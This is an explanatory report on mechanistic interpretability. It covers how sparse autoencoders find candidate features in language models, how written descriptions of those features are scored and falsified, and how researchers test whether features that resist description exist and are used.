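# Checking claims about neural-network features that have no human name

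## What it means to say that a network has learned a feature

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Programmers don't write the intermediate steps of its computation, so interpretability researchers try to recover them after training. They mostly work with features, which are components of the network's internal state that the network appears to compute with. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one feature in a small language model that responds to Arabic script and another that responds to DNA sequences. Researchers usually check a finding like this by writing a description of the feature ("text in Arabic script") and testing how well it predicts when the feature is active.

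A tester cannot always describe what a feature responds to. Suppose an auditor checking whether a language model has dangerous or hidden properties finds a component that activates on a recipe, a court judgment and a football report, but not on other texts much like them. When she sets it to zero, the model's output changes. She reads several hundred of the texts that activate it and cannot say what they have in common. She can perhaps report that the model contains something there, but surely not that it is harmless. Her reading also doesn't support the much larger claim that the model has a concept no human has.

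### From activations to candidate features

For each position in a text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the activation. We can picture a list of *d* numbers as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. A single number in the list (in many layers, the output of one "neuron") only occasionally tracks one property of the text. For example, one neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

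*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with the neurons. If features with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A feature's strength may depend on the text in a very complicated way; only this last step is a weighted sum. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The stored features interfere with one another, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but the network can tolerate this if most features are absent most of the time.

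Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a small network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions (h = Wx) and is trained to reconstruct them (y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). When the inputs were dense, the network represented the two most important features on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length one, a single active feature causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two. A negative b and the ReLU can remove both kinds of error. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model and distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap and some are still missing, from full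 representation, where every feature has a direction. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

If it does carry over, the auditor's component is probably not a neuron, and she will not find it by going through the neurons one at a time. The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation x as

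x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and the whole set of directions is the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) gives the strength of direction i in this activation. To compute it, the autoencoder subtracts a constant from the activation, takes a weighted sum of the result, adds another constant and replaces a negative answer with zero. Training adjusts the directions and the weights so as to make the following quantity small:

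(squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

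The autoencoder's training objective does not measure whether people can understand a feature. A direction that nobody can describe scores as well as one for "Arabic script" if it helps the reconstruction equally and is active as rarely. However, readability can still affect which settings researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues found no single satisfactory number for whether an autoencoder was working, so one of the guides they used was whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection. A team that chooses its settings this way may well end up with a more readable dictionary than training alone would produce.

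There are two reasons to call the directions only *candidate* features. First, the autoencoder learns from the network's activations, not its output, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, it could in theory pick up structure in the training texts that has no bearing on what the network does. Second, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, anyone who uses an autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. If the network spreads a component over a curved surface, for example, the autoencoder might split it into pieces, and the pieces might be hard to describe for that reason alone.

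### Three claims about one feature

Some of the trouble comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for a thing inside the network (a direction) and for a thing in the text or image (being in Arabic, having fur). The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates these using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle*, which is the internal item that does the representing, and the *content*, which is what it represents. In this report, "feature" always means the vehicle.

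The choice of definition matters more here than it usually does. Elhage and colleagues considered three. They doubted that every function of the input should count as a feature, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They also considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but hesitated because AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might discover an important chemical structure that people do not at first understand. Under that definition, an auditor who found a property that nobody understood would not have found a feature. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

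Once the vehicle is fixed, a researcher who says that a network has learned a feature could be making any of three claims. An *existence claim* is that the network contains and uses the feature, whether or not anyone can say what it means. A *meaning claim* is that the feature stands for a stated property. A *no-description claim* is that no description of a given kind and length fits the feature well enough.

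Suppose the auditor's component is active whenever the text so far contains an odd number of commas, and the network uses it to decide where the next comma goes. The existence claim is true. A colleague's suggestion that the component stands for formal writing is a false meaning claim. The claim that no English sentence describes the component is also false, though the auditor can't know this until somebody thinks of counting commas. For a direction drawn at random, which plays no part in the computation, the existence claim is false, but the no-description claim is very likely true because no short sentence is likely to fit how its value varies. Failing to describe something is therefore no evidence that the network uses it. A real feature also doesn't need a short description. If the component were active on exactly 10,000 passages that the network had memorised, and the passages had been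 chosen by coin toss, it would exist and no sentence would capture it, but the full list of passages would still describe it accurately. A no-description claim therefore has to state the kind and length of description it rules out.

Claiming that a feature exists must also mean more than that one can draw a line through the space of activations. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that any set of internal states defines a "property" in the mathematical sense, and that most such sets have no significance for the network. The paper reserves "representation" for an internal structure that varies systematically with some regularity across a defined class of contexts and reproducibly takes part in the network's computation or output. The auditor has some evidence for the second condition, because the output changed when she forced the component to zero.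 She would still need to rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect.

### What a meaning claim has to satisfy

Claims about what a feature means have to meet a stricter standard. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding showed how to test a language model for three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse. The set-up consists of a network performing a task, a pattern of activations h, and a property Z. The property has a finite set of labels, such as noun and verb or singular and plural, and each input has a true label.

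The *information* criterion is that the activations carry information about the label Z. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from an activation h, and evaluates it on inputs it has not seen. The amount of information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so the information is at least H(Z) minus the expected loss.

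*Use* requires that the network draw on this information to do its task. To test this, the researcher alters the activation so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain, while the results of probes for all other properties stay the same. The output should then get worse in a way that fits Z. For example, suppose a model choosing a verb after "the man with the children" gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If it gives each about half after the change, that is evidence that it was using grammatical number. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output has changed, but it still favors the singular verb just as strongly, so the change doesn't provide that evidence.

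The third criterion, *misrepresentation*, is that the activation must be able to represent Z incorrectly. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes this to the model representing "waltzes" as a verb. The test is to shift the activation towards "noun", change nothing else, and check whether the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable.

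All three criteria mention Z. Without labels nobody can train the probe, and without a fact about the input the activation cannot misrepresent anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation criterion belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. Leaving it out does not help the auditor, because the information criterion also needs labels. She can apply only the use criterion, and only in part. She can remove a component and measure what happens to the output without having a name for the component. But she cannot test whether the output degrades in an *expected* way, because she expects nothing in particular. She also loses some of the control, because Harding checks "all other properties unchanged" with probes for other named properties.

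She can still claim something weaker than representation in Harding's sense, but much stronger than the loose usage in machine learning that Harding warns about, in which any internal state counts as a "representation".

### Pointing to a feature without interpreting it

Even to claim that a network has learned a feature, an auditor must be able to specify which feature she means. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish *designation*, which specifies the internal structure under study, from *interpretation*, which states in human concepts what that structure encodes. An auditor can designate a structure with an index, a set of coordinates, a geometric description or a procedure that isolates it.

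Bricken and colleagues designated their Arabic feature by index when they named it A/1/3450, for network A, dictionary run 1, entry 3450. They designated another feature by procedure. In a dictionary for a second network trained from a different random start, they searched for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with that of A/1/3450 over about 41 million tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text). They found B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91. They could interpret both features, but the search didn't depend on that, so the auditor could run the same search for her component.

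Some ways of designating a feature can be used more widely than others. An entry number is useless without the dictionary it comes from, and coordinates apply to only one layer of one network. A procedure for finding the feature can be used on a second network, but it will return a best match even if that network has nothing like the original feature, so the report has to give the strength of the match along with the name.

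A feature that a researcher can designate but cannot interpret is *undescribed*, meaning that nobody has yet found an adequate description of it. Further work can change that quickly. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense to them at first but that they understood after a closer look. An *undescribable* feature is one for which no adequate description in human language is possible, however long people search.

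Ayonrinde and Jaburi make nearly the same distinction. They divide the concepts that a machine has and humans lack into those that humans could come to understand with effort, translation or good explanation, and "alien concepts", which permanently resist translation. Pierucci and colleagues' term "xeno-representation" is more ambiguous. It covers distinctions in the model for which no adequate human counterpart is *available*, which could mean available today or ever. An afternoon of failed attempts to interpret a feature can support calling it "undescribed", but calling it "undescribable" would require an argument about every description that anyone could write. Whether any feature in a real network is undescribable is disputed.

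### Methods that begin with a label

The existing literature is a poor guide to how common undescribed features are, because many of the standard methods start from a human label. Probes need labelled examples. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples. The method finds the flat boundary that best separates their activations and takes the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the concept's vector. Network Dissection, a method for image networks, compares the image regions that excite a neuron most with regions that a separate program has labelled from a fixed list of concepts such as "airplane" and "fur".

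Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, sees in the fixed list a version of what philosophers of science call the "bad lot" problem, in which the best hypothesis from a limited set may still be false because the set doesn't include the true one. A concept missing from the list cannot appear in the results. People can instead look at the image regions themselves, but one region fits many concepts. Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may be picking out a shiny tube with horizontal bars. TCAV is less restrictive than a fixed list because users may choose any concept and any number of examples, but they must still be able to think of the concept and illustrate it.

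So a negative result from one of these methods is narrow. If a probe for deception finds nothing, the auditor has learned something about deception as her labelled examples define it, but nothing about the component that fires on recipes and court judgments. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the familiar look of the features in the literature may reflect where researchers have searched more than what networks contain. This bias is real, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar features a better search would find, and there might be very few. Sparse autoencoders begin without a label, but as Pierucci and colleagues observe, researchers commonly judge the resulting dictionary by whether its entries can afterwards be given readable descriptions. That judgment depends heavily on how they score the descriptions.

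## How a written description of a feature is scored

Testers first collect texts that activate the feature, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common, such as "text in Arabic script". A second reader then uses only this description to predict the feature's activity on texts that the writer never saw. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

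A dictionary can hold millions of features, so language models now usually write the descriptions and make the predictions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of the procedure and measured how its details affect the result.

### Collecting examples and writing the description

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through each model and recorded where every feature was active. For each feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B forty activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. Some newer methods have a model describe an activation directly, without example texts, but somebody still has to test the description.

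A feature can lack a description, and so never be scored, because the text sample contained nothing that activates it. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were not active anywhere in a sample of 10 million tokens. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figure was 1%.

A passage can also be too short to show whether a description applies. Suppose again that the auditor's component is active whenever the text so far contains an odd number of commas. If a 32-token passage from the middle of a document has no commas, even a reader with the correct description can only guess whether the component is active, because they can't see how many commas came before. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts, and left those features for future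 work.

When the writer of a description sees only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the description tends to be concise and specific but misses many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range of strengths cover more cases but are sometimes too broad to be useful. A tester who scores a description only on the strongest activations will not notice if it fails on weaker ones.

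### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest of the automatic scores comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Then, using only the description, it guessed how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some further texts. If sₜ is the guess for token t, aₜ is the true activation, and s̄ and ā are their averages, the *simulation score* is the correlation

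r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)² )

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

Paulo and colleagues argued that a simpler test suits autoencoder features better. These features are inactive almost all the time, so it matters more *whether* a feature is active than how strongly. For the *detection score*, a language model reads the description and a passage, and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In their main comparison of descriptions, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of strengths, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is then

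(activating passages accepted + non-activating passages rejected) / all passages

and guessing gives about 0.5. Other researchers report the AUC, which is the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. When the reader can only answer yes or no, the AUC is the average of two rates: the share of activating passages accepted and the share of non-activating passages rejected. This average is also known as balanced accuracy.

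For the *fuzzing score*, the tester marks tokens in each passage, correctly in some and wrongly in others. The model judges which passages are marked correctly, and the score comes from counting its right and wrong answers in the same way. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another feature, whose description covers proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against real passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Detection and fuzzing each cost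 at most a fifth as much as simulation.

### How the choice of score decides the verdict

All of these scores compare predictions with activity, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts many of them in one mathematical framework. Different scores can rank the same descriptions in opposite orders. Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 10,000 passages, and a description matches 300 passages, of which 150 are among the 200. *Precision*, the share of matched passages on which the feature fires, is 150/300, or 50%. *Recall*, the share of the feature's passages that the description matches, is 150/200, or 75%.

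Raw accuracy is much higher, at 98%, because it counts both the 150 passages in the overlap and the 9,650 that neither the description nor the feature picks out. But a description that matched nothing would also score 98%, since the feature is inactive on 9,800 passages. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall of 75% with the share of those inactive cases that the description correctly leaves out, which is 98.5% (9,650 of 9,800). The result is about 87%.

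A broad description might instead match 1,000 passages, including all 200 correct ones, and a narrow one might match only 100, all correct. F1, a common way to combine precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum.

| Description | Precision | Recall | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (300 matches, 150 correct) | 50% | 75% | 98% | 87% | 0.60 |
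| Broad (1,000 matches, 200 correct) | 20% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 0.33 |
| Narrow (100 matches, 100 correct) | 100% | 50% | 99% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Matches nothing | undefined | 0% | 98% | 50% | 0 |

Balanced accuracy ranks the broad description first and the narrow one third, and F1 swaps them. If the auditor wants to find every text on which a worrying component might fire, she should care most about recall and may prefer the broad description. If she wants to claim that the component stands for the described property, it is a serious problem that four in five of the broad description's matches are wrong.

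A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages makes low precision hard to detect. With 100 of each, we would expect the original description to match 75 of the activating passages and one or two of the others, so about 98% of its matches would be correct, compared with 50% in the whole collection. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, warned in 2024 that the usual scores favor recall and that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Its remedy was to draw counterexamples from "neighbors", features whose directions in the dictionary are close to that of the feature under test. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, likewise searched for non-activating sentences that closely resemble activating ones, because existing descriptions tended to be too broad.

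If all 100 non-activating passages came from the 150 that the original description wrongly matches, the description's detection score would fall from about 0.87 to 0.375, which is worse than guessing. So a detection score means little unless the tester reports how she chose the non-activating passages.

### Whether a second test would give the same score

Even with a fixed formula, a feature's score can change a lot from one run to the next. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. They measured consistency with the ratio

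variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature across repeats)

A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score relative to the others, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its values were 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when a different model wrote the descriptions, and 0.82 and 0.93 when only the wording changed. But they fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with a new random draw of activating examples. On that test, simulation was slightly below zero for both models.

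Across four text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, though the scores of individual features rose and fell. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. An auditor can put some trust in a dictionary's average score, but she should score her own component on several draws and report the spread.

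These numbers don't prove that the scores are mostly noise. The ratio is also low when features differ little from one another, even if each score moves only slightly. And each collection had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, so rare features may have had few examples. The result for fuzzing is harder to dismiss. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but van der Ben and colleagues found that it reached only 0.24 and 0.27 when they reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. They advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

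### Trying to break a description

A good description should hold up when someone tries to disprove it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's best descriptions this way, choosing 300 neurons at random from those whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

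On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for random pairings of neurons and descriptions. However, among these 300 top-scoring neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description.

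Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong description can score well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron: the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the faulty description will almost always get a perfect score. To catch the error, the tester has to deliberately write a sentence containing "2001".

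When a description is loosely worded, its score also depends on how generously the second reader interprets it. One of GPT-4's descriptions was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to".

More recent work has tested descriptions of higher-level properties. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Other researchers had taken this difference as evidence that the features represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each one, such as "wait" or "let", into text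 that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples to the "reasoning" label on 248 of the features that passed this test. It wrote texts that copied the style of the activating passages but contained no reasoning. One began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". Gemini also paraphrased the reasoning passages without changing their meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its previous maximum, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features still qualified as a reasoning feature.

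The 45–90% figure includes small effects, and Ma, Liang and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a positive result more likely. The 248 failures are better evidence against single features that track reasoning in general, because each label was tested against counterexamples aimed at that feature. As Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the network might still represent reasoning across many features, or in a form that no single direction captures.

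Ma, Liang and colleagues also suggest why an autoencoder might represent cue words better than the behavior that comes with them. In their simplified model, the activation during reasoning has a fixed part, for a cue such as "wait", and a varying part that depends on the wording and steps of the argument. The varying part is spread over many directions. The autoencoder's penalty on activity sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the rest by λ/2. Suppose both parts have a length of about 1, λ is 0.5, and the varying part is spread over 100 directions. Its components are then typically about 0.1, and only about 1% of them exceed the threshold of 0.25, while the cue shrinks only to 0.75. If real autoencoders behave this way, some readable features in a dictionary will represent cues for behavior that the dictionary mostly fails to capture.

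Contrastive tests compare texts that differ in the described property and as little else as possible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists the contrastive stories of the CE-Bench benchmark (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) among these tests. Suppose an auditor suspects that a component responds to blame. She could write two versions of a story, one in which a character blames her brother for a broken window and one in which she only mentions that he broke it. If the component responds equally to both, the shared subject matter is a better explanation than blame. What to hold constant depends on the claim. A feature for a grammatical property should still respond when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not.

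In an adversarial test, the tester searches for changes to a text that alter the feature's activity but not the described property. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines this kind of robustness for the human-readable concepts that researchers attach to features. Such robustness matters to an auditor who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because someone trying to avoid setting it off will not write typical texts.

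### One description for many features

A description can be accurate and still fail to single out a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the short labels that human experts had written for 722 features from two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

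McCann also measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Ordinary detection scores cannot show whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because they test each feature separately. If the description "plural nouns" predicts two similar features well, it gets a high score for both. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the tester collects texts that activate f but not g, and texts that activate g but not f. A language model reads the description of f and rates how likely each text is to activate it. The texts are then compared in pairs, one from each group. The score is the share of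 pairs in which the f text gets the higher rating, averaged over several similar features. A description that fits f and g equally well scores about 0.5. With the suggested settings, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet run it on real features.

The figure of 82.1% probably overstates the problem for an auditor. Many features with the same label are related. For example, a network may carry the information that a noun is plural through several layers, and the same label is then correct at each of them. The labels also averaged only about three words. The experts noted separately that some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or scientific contexts, so a longer description could have told at least some of them apart. But the result does rule out the common shortcut of identifying a feature by its label alone. An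 auditor who reads that a model "uses the plural-noun feature" doesn't know which of many components this means, so she still needs a designation such as an index. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise reserve their strongest grade of evidence for descriptions that survive hard counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

### What a feature causes

All the scores so far concern a feature's *input side*, the texts that activate it. A description can instead cover the *output side*, what the feature makes the model do. One side can be much easier to describe than the other. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple description in terms of its inputs and scored only 0.6 on detection. When they activated it, the model produced words associated with reputation.

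They score an output-side description z by changing the feature while the model writes, and comparing the result with what the model writes normally:

average of [ log p(z | text written with the change) − log p(z | text written normally) ]

Here p(z | text) is the probability that a second language model assigns to the description z after reading the text. The score is high if the changed text makes the description much easier to guess. Very strong changes can force the model to repeat a few words, and such text is easy to describe, so testers should compare only changes of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between this score and the fuzzing score in Gemma 2 9B, meaning that features that are hard to describe from their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe from their effects.

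Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for both sides in the weights, without running any text to find them. Let wᵢ be the weights that determine when feature i becomes active, and dᵢ its direction in the dictionary. The language model has a vector eₜ that represents token t when it reads it, and a vector uₜ that it uses to score t as a possible next token. Liu and Deng compute, for every token t,

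input score = wᵢ · eₜ  and  output score = norm(dᵢ) · uₜ

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it scores the next token. A high input score means that the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means that the feature pushes the model towards producing the token. One feature in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top output tokens.

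Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in both spelling and the model's own vectors, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. On the output side, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions, averaged over layers. Liu and Deng set the cutoffs by hand, so these shares don't estimate how many features have a meaning. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any early features passed on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer. On the input side, the pass rate started very high and became negligible after the first third of the network. A researcher who checks only one side of that model will miss many features that are easy to describe from the other.

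To check the output scores, Liu and Deng set features to zero in real runs of the model and measured the change in the score of the token that each feature was expected to promote most. In 88–100% of comparisons, that token's score changed more than it did when they removed a comparison feature of matched size that had failed the three conditions. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the tested features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. This is good evidence that a feature's direct effect on the output can be read from the weights, though the test covered only tokens already picked out using the weights.

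Most features failed the test, but they may still be describable. Some may respond to a topic or a style that no small group of similar tokens captures. Others may affect attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier parts of a text a model draws on at each point. Liu and Deng note that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without corresponding to any recognizable token on either side. The auditor's component, which fires on a recipe, a court judgment and a football report, could be of this kind. A low score could also be due to a poor description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual scores do not separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature.

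### From a high score to a meaning claim

A high input-side score means that the description predicts the feature's activity on the texts the tester used. Any other description that gives the same predictions on those texts gets the same score. Suppose the test set for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature contained Arabic but no Hebrew. "Text in Arabic script" and "text in a script that runs from right to left" would then get the same score. Adding Hebrew would distinguish between them, but a tester would know to add it only if they had thought of the second description.

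A high score does not show that the network uses the concept named in the description, because simulation, detection and fuzzing scores don't depend on what happens after the feature becomes active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even autoencoders with random components can be competitive with trained ones on such tests. Huang and colleagues tested this use directly for some of OpenAI's neurons. They gave a model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the value of a supposed "years" neuron with its value from the same prompt about 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most of their tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant tokens worked much better, and that method needs no written description.

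## How a feature is shown to exist without describing it

An auditor who cannot describe a component can still test whether the network contains and uses it. She can look for it in new text and in dictionaries trained from other random starts, predict its effect on the output, and replace it with something else after recording the expected result. The tests get stronger in that order, because each rules out some false positives that the earlier ones do not.

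### Fresh text

In the weakest test, the auditor fixes the component's direction and the weights that compute its strength, then runs the network on texts that were not used to find it. She measures how often and how strongly the component is active, and which other features are active at the same time. If it was active on one token in 2,000 in the first sample but on none of ten million new tokens, its activity probably came from something specific to the first sample, such as a web page that appeared many times.

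Being active at the same rate on fresh text is little evidence that a component is a real feature, since a component is a fixed formula that gives an answer for any text. A random direction whose threshold lets through one token in 2,000 will let through about the same share of a fresh sample from the same source. Its activity can even look orderly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues) reports an experiment in which the weights that determine which texts each feature responds to were fixed at random, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the dictionary directions. Roughly 30% of the features still had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

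### Recurrence in other dictionaries

A harder test is to train the autoencoder again from different random weights and look for the same direction. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, compare two dictionaries with directions a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, all of length one, by computing

consistency = (1/n) · (largest possible sum of |aᵢ · bⱼ| over one-to-one pairings)

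An auditor can compare two sets of directions by pairing them one to one and adding up the absolute cosines of the angles between partners. The absolute cosine is 1 if two directions lie on the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total, but a direction's partner in that pairing may not be its nearest match. Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has cosines of 0.85 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. The best pairing joins a₁ to b₂ and a₂ to b₁, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.0, even though a₁ is closer to b₁. An auditor who cares about a single direction should therefore report its nearest match as well as its partner.

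Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 directions three times each on activations from Pythia-160M. The TopK type, which keeps only the k strongest features of each activation, reached a consistency of about 0.80. This is well above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space typically has a cosine of only about 0.15. But Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to what is attainable than to what is typical. They cite overlaps as low as 30% for standard autoencoders. Rare features also recur less reliably. The average cosine was 0.964 for the 33 most frequent features, but 0.514 for the 127 that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens.

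Under ideal conditions, features should mathematically recur across training runs. Two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if both reconstruct the data perfectly using k features at a time, neither produces the same activation from two different combinations of k features, and the data contain enough different combinations. Real autoencoders reconstruct imperfectly, and their size rarely matches the number of features in the network. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 directions for artificial data made from 80 known features, its directions matched the true ones well (0.95), but two training runs matched each other less well (0.77). Several entries could represent the same true feature, and each run learned a different selection, so a component that fails to recur may still be real.

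*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that dictionaries trained from different random starts had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. However, the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

The result also depends on the tool, even when the network stays the same. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the autoencoder's quick calculation of feature strengths with a separate optimization for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this raised the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six standard autoencoders, and the consistency of feature strengths by 35.9%.

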